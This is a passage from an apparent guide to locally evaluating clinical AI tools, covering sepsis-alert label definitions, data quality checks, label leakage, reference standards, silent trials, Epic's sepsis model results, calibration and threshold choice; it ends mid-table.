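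The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The study did not follow patients to see whether the new label improved their health. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because a condition counts only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are.

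Human review did little to correct the error. Doctors saw extra information from the chart before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, so the difference could be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. Someone therefore has to check the target before the tool reaches end users.

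A domain expert can do much of this without statistics by asking clinicians to describe patients who need the help but wouldn't have the label, and patients who have the label but don't need the help. For a cost label, the first might be a man with uncontrolled diabetes who can't get time off work for appointments, and the second a healthy woman who is about to have an expensive knee replacement. If clinicians can easily think of many such patients, the label is probably wrong.

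### Which definition of sepsis

Sepsis has several official definitions, so the target of a sepsis alert depends on which one its developers choose. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against three of these definitions over the same 198,494 hospital visits. The model was the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which the Mass General Brigham health system had trained on its own patients using the Sepsis-3 definition.

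| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Depending on the definition of sepsis, positive predictive value ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%, and the median warning before onset ranged from 1.4 to 4.5 hours. A vendor could truthfully quote 0.94 to a hospital whose doctors care about a different set of patients. The expert should choose the definition that fits the alert's purpose and ask for figures that use it.

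The Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event definitions also depend partly on whether clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient may count as healthy, and an alert that caught the case would count as a false alarm. These are the patients the hospital most wants to find, so the expert should look for some of them by hand, for instance among unexpected deaths and transfers to intensive care.

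Drafting tools also have targets. If a developer judges drafted replies to patient portal messages by how little doctors edit them, a high score could mean that the drafts are good or that the doctors are in a hurry. A better target is a clinician-written list of what a safe reply to each type of message must contain.

### Six checks on the data

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than 40 problems that can arise between recording patient data at the bedside and using them in a model. A data analyst can find strange values, but often only a clinician can explain them. It makes sense to check the choice of patients first, because correcting units is wasted work if the data describe the wrong people.

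**Who is in the data.** Some records do not belong to real patients. Hospitals create test patients to try out software, and Albu and colleagues also mention administrative admissions created so that staff can send laboratory samples from beds or equipment. Faulty links between systems can join one person's results to another's admission, which analysts can detect by comparing dates of birth. Missing groups are harder to notice. Dutta and colleagues excluded direct admissions to psychiatry, and only one of the 1,397 obstetric admissions they included met the Sepsis-3 definition, so a hospital would learn almost nothing from that study about using the alert on its maternity ward.

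A large group of easy cases can also make a model look better than it is. About 68% of the visits in the study were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

**How local staff record each input.** The sepsis model came with a fixed set of inputs, and the hospital's team had to match each one to a local field. A hospital might store respiratory rate in three fields: a monitor reading, a nurse's count and a ventilator setting. All three look plausible, but an intensive care nurse knows that the ventilator setting is the machine's rate and may be a poor guide to how fast the patient would breathe alone. Similarly, for a drafting tool, the team has to check whether the medicine list shows only what patients take now or also includes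 old prescriptions that nobody has removed.

**An input is useless if it reaches the record after the decision it should inform.** A model trained on old records can use it anyway, which can make the model's measured accuracy misleading. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to one Boston hospital. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.976, and its strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. But the hospital had finalised the codes only after discharge, so they would not have been available to predict a death during the stay.

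They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used versions of the same public database, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the current admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. This is not direct evidence about commercial products, and some of the codes were for chronic conditions that doctors would already have known about. But since researchers made this mistake with a well-documented public database, a hospital should ask whether its vendor made it with a private one.

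Delays of an hour or two in entering data also matter. If a nurse measures a blood pressure at 8:00 and enters it at 9:40, a test that uses measurement times gives the model the reading 100 minutes earlier than it would be available on the ward. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored each value. They warn against relying on the "present on admission" flag attached to diagnosis codes, because coders add it after they assign the codes.

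**Missing values.** Clinicians order tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing lactate result often means that nobody thought the patient was very ill. But it may also be missing because a laboratory analyser broke down. Developers also have to decide how to fill blanks. In the Mass General Brigham study, a blank oxygen field counted as room air, meaning that the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. This is usually a sensible guess, but if a nurse has started oxygen and not yet charted it, the model receives a reassuring value for a deteriorating patient. A respiratory nurse can say how often that happens and on which wards.

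**Units and codes.** A lactate of 2 millimoles per litre is the same as about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so a model built for the first unit but given the second will process a nearly normal result as dangerously high. Plotting each input separately by ward and by month usually reveals such errors as a second cluster or a sudden jump. Diagnosis codes also change. US hospitals moved to a new code set in October 2015, so any model trained on data from both before and after that date depends on how someone translated between the two sets. Albu and colleagues caution against correcting everything, since a correction helps only if the live system can make the same one. If a developer removes impossible values from the training data by hand, the model will still receive them in use.

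**One check is whether the inputs merely show that a clinician already suspects the disease.** Doctors order blood cultures, lactate and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. A model that uses those orders can predict sepsis well from the doctors' suspicion alone, but its alerts may then tell them only what they already suspect. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023) describes a sepsis algorithm that reportedly relied on antibiotic orders, did well on past records and did worse on new patients. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) describes a more extreme form in autism screening, where some models take as inputs the questionnaire answers that determine the label, so they learn little more than the scoring rule.

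The best check is to score only the predictions made before the first such order. For an earlier version of Epic's model, this reduced the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, according to earlier work that Dutta and colleagues cite. The second version seems better. In their own study, its accuracy for Sepsis-3 held up before orders for cultures or antibiotics but fell to 0.75 before the first lactate order. That fall is hard to interpret because a separate measure of how many alerts are correct rose, so the mix of patients had probably changed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports only a small drop at four health systems, with values of 0.80 to 0.90 when the model was scored against clinicians' own recognition. For the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to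 7.1 hours.

### Building a reference standard

A computer query can supply the reference standard for thousands of records, but people have to check the query. Dutta and colleagues confirmed theirs by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. At a sepsis rate of 2.9%, a simple random sample of 35 would contain about one case. A hospital that copies the method should therefore include more patients whom the query labels as septic.

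For difficult diagnoses, experts read the charts themselves. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022), a panel judged that 151 of 357 acutely ill Dutch patients seen on home visits had developed sepsis within 72 hours. In a US project, *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016), manual chart review confirmed 549 cases among 132,748 emergency visits.

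A hospital can follow the same approach on a smaller scale:

1. The domain expert writes a one-page definition with examples of borderline cases, such as a patient whose low blood pressure could be due to bleeding.
2. An analyst selects charts with and without alerts, and hides the tool's output.
3. Two clinicians read every chart separately and record a verdict, without discussing cases.
4. The analyst measures how often they agreed.
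5. A third clinician decides the disputed cases, or the three discuss them, and the analyst keeps the original verdicts.

The reviewers should read the whole chart, including what happened later. A model's inputs should not include this later information, but it helps the reviewers establish the truth. The reviewers should be people who did not propose or buy the tool.

### What agreement between experts means for accuracy

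Suppose two doctors review 100 patients' charts. They agree that 13 patients had sepsis and 73 did not. They disagree on the other 14, and each doctor says that seven of those had sepsis.

| | Doctor B: sepsis | Doctor B: no sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: sepsis | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Doctor A: no sepsis | 7 | 73 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 86% of charts, which sounds good. But most patients don't have sepsis, so two doctors who each called sepsis in a random 20% of charts would also agree often. Both would say "sepsis" in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of charts and "no sepsis" in 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the doctors achieved:

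kappa = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With 100 charts, this estimate could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If each doctor had diagnosed sepsis in half the charts, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72, so a hospital should report the full table along with kappa.

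If Doctor A's verdicts were the reference standard and Doctor B were the tool, B would have a sensitivity of 13 in 20, or 65%. An AI tool that exactly reproduced a competent doctor's judgement would get the same score. The choice of standard can also change the result for a real alert. If the alert went off for 12 of the 13 agreed cases and seven of the 14 disputed ones, its sensitivity would be 92% (12 of 13) counting only cases that both doctors called sepsis, but 70% (19 of 27) counting cases that either doctor did. When the standard is this uncertain, a claim that one product is three percentage points more sensitive than another means little.

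Adjudication gives every chart a final answer, but the disputed ones remain uncertain. If kappa is low, the expert should find out why the doctors disagreed, tighten the definition and have them review a new set of charts. The hospital can then test the alert's accuracy on its own patients. If agreement remains low, it should report accuracy separately for clear and disputed cases.

### Experts are often missing from the guidance

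Published guidance gives clinicians little part in these checks. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising decision support tools. Nine made no recommendation on involving health professionals. Most of the other 23 treated them as users of the finished tool, and fewer treated them as experts who could shape it. None recommended involving them in preparing the data, although clinicians know how diagnoses get into the record and how treatment differs between hospitals.

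Evans and colleagues found that none of the formal checklists they reviewed presented clinicians as experts, and they worry that developers treat reporting checklists as instructions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a developer who followed a respected checklist asked a clinician about the data. The review covers general frameworks in English published up to September 2024, and a gap in a framework doesn't prove that developers leave clinicians out.

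There is less evidence on what experts change when they are involved. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Strategic Governance of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Algorithm Development*, logged every intervention by one physician who used several AI models to write guidance for parents whose child has a febrile seizure, a convulsion brought on by fever. The work took about four hours on one day in July 2025. The physician intervened 19 times, most often while the models were drafting and revising the decision steps. They classed eight interventions as clinical judgement, five as safety review, three as making the guidance easier to use and two as adjusting prompts, a total of 18 rather than the 19 reported.

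In one intervention, the AI draft told parents to give prescribed emergency medicine, such as diazepam, if a seizure lasted more than five minutes. The physician changed this to tell parents to call 911 for instructions first. Another expert might have kept the draft, since doctors often prescribe the medicine so that parents can give it themselves. Two outside paediatricians found no critical errors in the final version, though one doubted that frightened parents would wait five minutes before acting.

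The categories are weak evidence because Ahn invented the method, did the work and sorted the interventions afterwards. No second person sorted them independently, so there is no measure of agreement such as kappa. The comparison with a fully automated system is also uneven, because the outside paediatricians did not review that system's output. It took 68 minutes to run, and its own AI critics listed 17 problems. The study supports logging what experts change and why, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many corrections it will need, particularly with newer models.

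### Who checks what, and what the developer must put in writing

Within the responsibilities already assigned for the sepsis alert, a hospital could divide these checks as follows.

| Check | Who does it | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The label matches the clinical need | Intensive care physician | Clinicians can easily name sick patients it would miss |
| The data include patients like the hospital's own | Data analyst and a clinician from each ward | A ward where the alert will run has almost no cases |
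| Local fields mean what the model expects | Clinical systems manager and a bedside nurse | Two wards record the same input differently |
| Inputs arrive in time | Interface analyst | Staff enter values hours after measuring them |
| Blanks, units and codes are correct | Data analyst, who takes odd values to a clinician | An input jumps on one date or in one ward |
| The model adds to what clinicians suspect | Intensive care physician and data analyst | Accuracy collapses before the first sepsis order |
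| The reference standard is sound | Two independent reviewers and an adjudicator | Low kappa, or no record of the original verdicts |

End users contribute to several of these checks but don't own any of them. The governance lead does not need to repeat the work, but should see the results before the tool moves on to local testing and should require the following from the developer in writing:

- the exact definition of the label, the reason for choosing it and the alternatives considered;
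- the sites, dates and exclusions for the training data, with the number of patients and cases in each major group;
- for every input, its source, unit and plausible range, the time at which it becomes available, and what the model does when it is missing;
- accuracy before clinicians order tests or treatment for the disease, as well as overall;
- who set the reference standard, whether they could see the model's output, and how often they agreed before adjudication.

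The third item extends the "variable availability statement" that Ramadan and colleagues want researchers to publish with their models. The request is reasonable, since at least one developer, Epic, makes a full account of how it developed its sepsis model available to customers. Some developers will still call these details confidential. If a developer won't say what its model predicts or when the inputs arrive, the domain expert can't complete the first check, and a high-tier tool should not proceed.

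## Testing reliability on local patients

A tool that predicts the right outcome from clean data can still perform poorly at a particular hospital. Before anyone acts on its output, a data scientist and the domain expert test it on the hospital's own patients. They run it first on past records and then in a silent trial, in which the tool processes live patient data but the people giving care can't see its output. Then they write a recommendation for the governance lead.

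### Past records first, then a silent trial

For the retrospective test, the data scientist takes the exact version the hospital would use, runs it on past admissions, such as last year's, and compares its output with the reference standard. A year of records can provide data on thousands of patients within days, at no risk to them. The records must come from a period that the developer did not use for training. Mass General Brigham trained its sepsis model on visits from January to May 2023, and Dutta and colleagues tested it on visits from March to August 2024.

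Past records can't show whether the live connection works. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery. On past images, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model classed every kidney as needing surgery. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more right-sided disease, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC to 0.57 at best. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. After the team converted them, the AUC rose to about 0.85. A retrained version reached at least 0.91 in a second silent trial.

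| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Accuracy, calibration and subgroup results in large numbers, and the effect of different thresholds | Whether live data arrive complete, on time and in the right format |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on current patients, missing inputs, delays, and how many alerts each ward would get | Whether staff would notice the output and act on it, and whether patients would benefit |

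*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds another useful count to the silent trial, how often the model is run on patients it was not built for. In a further check, which needs no sepsis cases, the data scientist recalculates the live system's scores from the stored records and investigates every patient whose two scores differ.

Some silent trials need an ethics board's review. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that US boards can usually use a faster procedure for them. The hospital should decide beforehand whether anyone will see the scores in real time. A researcher who sees a very high score for an untreated patient will find it hard to justify staying silent. The hospital can avoid this problem by storing the scores unseen until the patient has gone home.

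A clean silent trial is harder to run if the hospital already uses a sepsis alert. A nurse who responds to an alert may get a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under the Sepsis-3 definition those orders count towards classifying the patient as a sepsis case. The alert then appears correct partly because it prompted those orders.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 published silent trials from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all the trials reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer reported checking the AI's outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its lead wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the eye-care magazine mivision.

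Even a good silent trial does not measure how clinicians will behave. *TRIAGE* distinguishes silent trials from studies in which clinicians see the output, which are needed to measure the effect on decisions and outcomes.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known local test of a clinical AI tool was of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals were already using. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's health system had a licence. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh, who chaired the health system's new committee on machine learning, noticed that nobody independent had validated the model.

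Singh's group compared the model's scores, which it updated every 15 minutes, with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. That was within Epic's recommended range, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* noted. The published counts give this table:

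| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model alerted on 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%), and its positive predictive value was 12%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified. The hospital would therefore have had about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have speeded up.

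The AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan group used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and excluded scores generated after the clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

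Michigan was one health system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest comes from the test described earlier that used only predictions made before treatment, and the highest from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

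Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and can be trained on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026 by a group that includes Wong and Singh, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The table shows each health system's results at the score threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

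| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version of Epic's model performed better than the first at all four sites. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The second version's AUCs are also in line with Epic's own figures, whereas the AUCs in 2021 were not. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

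Two features of the study make the second version look somewhat better than it may be. That version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may already have suspected sepsis in many of them. The alerts were also live, so they may have influenced which patients counted as septic. The researchers could not run both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. Sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

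Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores, and they found a similar AUC for Sepsis-3. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 20%.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital with an Epic sepsis alert should therefore check which version it has before relying on any of these results.

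Some rival models have reported higher accuracy, but usually on different patients and with different definitions. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter in an online guide for academic medical centres, describes the Cleveland Clinic's use of a system from Bayesian Health across more than 760,000 encounters. The system reportedly found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. Without the counts behind these ratios, another hospital can't work out how many alerts its nurses would receive.

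Evidence on survival is even weaker. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model might improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives.

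### Why an alert is less reliable where sepsis is rare

MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four systems but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, mainly because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The alert from the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, can illustrate this effect in two hospitals with 1,000 admissions each.

| | 70 sepsis cases | 20 sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
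| Correct alerts (80% of cases) | 56 | 16 |
| False alerts (10% of the others) | 93 | 98 |
| All alerts | 149 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 14% |

Nurses in the first hospital would find sepsis in more than one in three patients with an alert, and nurses in the second would find it in about one in seven. The second hospital could reasonably decide to run the alert only on wards where sepsis is more common. It would then have to measure sensitivity and specificity again on those wards, because both can also change with the mix of patients.

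Developers can also count alerts in different ways. The positive predictive values of 13% to 26% at the four systems count each encounter once. When the researchers counted every 15-minute score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis began within four hours, the value was 2% to 4%. The per-encounter value is a better guide if the hospital uses the alert to put patients on a watch list, and the per-score value is better if nurses must act on each alert at once. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

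### How many patients the test needs

Estimates of sensitivity depend on the number of sepsis cases, so a test with thousands of patients can still be too small. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs:

cases = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 2% of admissions involve sepsis, collecting 246 cases takes about 12,300 admissions. At 7%, it takes about 3,500. With a 2% sepsis rate, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need about seven months, while one with 2,000 would need about six years. The retrospective test therefore usually has to supply most of the cases. The silent trial can be shorter if its main purpose is to confirm that the live system behaves the same way.

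Other kinds of tool need fewer patients. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital silently tested a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions over six months. Every patient has a length of stay, so every admission helped to test the model. At a 2% sepsis rate, the same number of admissions would include about 21 sepsis cases, and the estimate of a sepsis model's sensitivity could be off by 17 percentage points in either direction.

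### Calibration and the choice of threshold

In the Mass General Brigham study, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, though staff may read it that way. For Sepsis-3, predicted and observed risks differed by about five percentage points on average, a large gap given that only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

The data scientist can correct the displayed risk by grouping patients with similar scores and counting how many had sepsis. If 15% of patients who scored between 20 and 39 had sepsis, the screen can show 15% for that group. This simple form of recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it doesn't help the tool find patients it had ranked too low. The data scientist should then check the new percentages on different patients.

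A display can also make a well-calibrated score misleading. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a tool in Taiwan that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure during dialysis. Its alert threshold is 0.355, but the dashboard rescales the output so that the threshold appears as 0.50. This gives staff a convenient dividing line, but a nurse could read 0.50 as a 50% chance of a dangerous drop.

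Choosing the threshold is a clinical decision because it sets how many false alerts staff will handle to find one more sick patient. The results from Dutta and colleagues let readers compare two thresholds per 10,000 visits, 294 of which involve sepsis.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (a score of 9) | 82% | 242 | 1,878 |
| Higher | 60% | 176 | 704 |

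The lower threshold finds 66 more cases and produces 1,174 more false alerts, or about 18 for each extra case. Using it may be worthwhile if an alert leads to a two-minute check by a nurse, but almost certainly isn't if an alert leads straight to antibiotics.

Decision curve analysis turns this judgement into a calculation. Clinicians first state how many false alerts they would accept for each correct one, and the analyst works out:

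net benefit = correct alerts − (false alerts / acceptable false alerts per correct one)

If they would accept 9, the higher threshold is better, with a net benefit of 98 against 33. If they would accept 29, the lower threshold is better, with 177 against 152. Dutta and colleagues found the model useful only in situations like the second, where a false alert does little harm.

The intensive care physician and the nurses who will respond should agree on the acceptable number before they see the results. In Toronto, the clinical experts set a target of 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction could be especially harmful. In the second silent trial, the resulting threshold gave a sensitivity of at least 97%, but the model wrongly flagged about half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. A threshold chosen on old data can perform differently on new patients, so the team has to check it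 again.

### Results for subgroups

A hospital should test whether the tool works for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and on different wards. Dutta and colleagues tested a model that predicted Sepsis-3 within eight hours and found AUCs of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all intensive care patients have abnormal vital signs, which makes it harder to pick out those with sepsis.

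Subgroup results often rest on very few cases. If a group accounts for 10% of the 246 sepsis cases in a test, the estimate of sensitivity for that group is based on about 25 patients and could be off by 16 percentage points either way. To measure that group as precisely as the whole hospital, the test would need about 123,000 admissions.

Published confidence intervals can be narrow even when a result is based on very few patients. For obstetric admissions, Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80 (interval 0.78 to 0.81) under one sepsis definition and 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) under another. Each figure is based on one septic patient. The intervals are narrow because the method resamples patients already in the study, so it can't show how a second septic patient would have scored. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls, with an interval from 100% to 100%, based on six kidneys.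 A standard exact calculation gives a lower limit of 54%.

The choice of measure also matters. At the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, the researchers compared scores and AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and saw no major differences beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. This is reassuring, but two groups with the same AUC can still differ in sensitivity at the alert threshold if sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores. The report should therefore give the numbers of cases found and missed in each group.

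When a group is too small for a useful percentage, the domain expert can read the chart of every missed case in it. Three missed patients who all had the same blank input would point to a fault that the hospital can fix. The hospital can also pool results with other hospitals, or delay the launch on a ward where it has almost no evidence.

### Scoring drafts against a rubric

A drafted note or reply has no single correct version, so clinicians score it against a rubric, a fixed set of questions with defined answers. Liu and colleagues list correctness, completeness, helpfulness and potential harm among the qualities to score. They also acknowledge that their hospital's drafting tool for dialysis rounds has been in use since April 2024 without prospective clinical validation.

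Omissions are the hardest errors to see because the note still looks complete. *Clinical Domain* gives the examples of an allergy the patient mentioned in passing and new chest pain that the tool treated as an old complaint. Before opening the draft, raters should listen to the visit or read its transcript and list what the note must contain. They should then mark what is missing from the draft and look for inventions, which are statements that neither the visit nor the chart supports. They grade each error by the harm it could do if nobody caught it.

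| Severity | Omission | Invention |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The cough is worse at night | The patient "feels well rested" |
| Moderate | The patient needs a repeat blood test in two weeks | A normal abdominal examination that the doctor did not perform |
| Severe | The patient is allergic to penicillin | A blood thinner that the patient does not take |

The sample should include difficult visits, such as those with an interpreter, several medical problems or a change of medicine. At least two clinicians should score each draft separately, and the analyst should measure their agreement as for the sepsis charts. Disagreements about severity are often worth discussing, because a pharmacist may know that a wrong dose that looks minor is dangerous. Mixing in notes that doctors wrote unaided, without telling the raters which are which, helps the hospital find out whether the tool does worse than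 doctors, who also leave things out.

Average scores are a poor basis for a decision. A tool could average 4.8 out of 5 over 300 drafts and still have left out three serious allergies. The hospital should report the number of drafts with a severe error. Even if raters find none in a random sample of *n* drafts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 drafts. To rule out a rate above one in 2,000, they would have to read about 6,000 drafts without finding one.

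Few hospitals can spare clinicians for that much reading, but another language model could score the drafts, and clinicians could read only the ones it flags. Suppose 60 of 6,000 drafts contain a severe error, and the scoring model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other drafts. Clinicians would then read 226 drafts instead of 6,000, of which 48 would contain a severe error and 178 would not. They would not see the other 12 drafts with severe errors, because the model had passed them.

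The hospital can learn the 80% figure only by comparing the scoring model with human raters who haven't seen its results. A random sample of 300 drafts would contain about three severe errors, too few for a reliable comparison. Clinicians can get more by planting errors in good drafts, though these may be easier to find than natural ones. The scoring model may also miss the same errors as the drafting tool, especially if both are built on the same underlying model. If it is given only the transcript, it can't detect that the microphone missed a sentence. Using a model to sort drafts for human reading is reasonable, but clinicians should still grade the severe errors and read some of the drafts it passed.

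### The written recommendation

The data scientist and the domain expert should write down what would count as a pass before they see any results. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that 65% sensitivity was acceptable all along. Their recommendation can be two pages long and should contain:

- the version tested, the dates, and the patients they left out;
- the full table of correct, false and missed alerts, or the count of errors in drafts by severity;
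- the threshold, the expected number of alerts per ward and shift, and who chose it;
- subgroup results with the number of cases behind each;
- faults found in the silent trial, and whether a repeat test confirmed the repairs;
- what nobody has tested yet, such as how nurses will respond.

Local testing should end with a decision to launch the tool, launch it only on certain wards, repair and retest it, or reject it. For the sepsis alert, the chief quality officer then decides whether the accuracy is good enough to proceed. The results can also be used in other documents. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a team in England that ran a chest X-ray tool in silent mode, then used the findings to configure it and to prepare the DCB0160 safety case.

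### How many hospitals test their tools, and who does it

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports federal survey data on US hospitals that use predictive AI. In 2024, 82% of these hospitals said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Fewer said they had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), but these shares had risen from 63% and 44% a year earlier.

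Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* shows that the older figures of 61% and 44% that Palmieri and colleagues quote come from the 2023 survey. They are so close to the 2023 figures for "all or most" models that they probably measure nearly the same thing.

Another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, so very few said they did no testing. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the hospital's models, the governance lead probably has no written recommendations on file. Only about half of the hospitals responded. The published results also don't show how thorough the testing was, so a hospital that looked at a vendor's dashboard and one that confirmed 246 sepsis cases might both have answered yes.

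Published studies can't fill this gap, because hospitals rarely publish their tests. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases for empirical studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. Their criteria were narrow, since Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent trials alone. But even 75 is few compared with the number of hospitals using these tools.

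In the 2024 survey, three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as responsible for evaluation. These groups included a committee or task force for predictive AI (66% of hospitals), department leaders (60%), a clinical decision support committee (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. That works if each group checks something different, but the survey doesn't show whether hospitals divide the work this way. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing.

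## Testing usability with clinicians and training them

Nobody on the ward sees the tool's output during a silent trial, so an alert can pass the trial and still fail when nurses have to use it. The next step is to have end users test the tool. They can answer four questions that a data scientist can't answer from records.

| Question | How a sepsis alert might fail | How a drafting tool might fail |
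|---|---|---|
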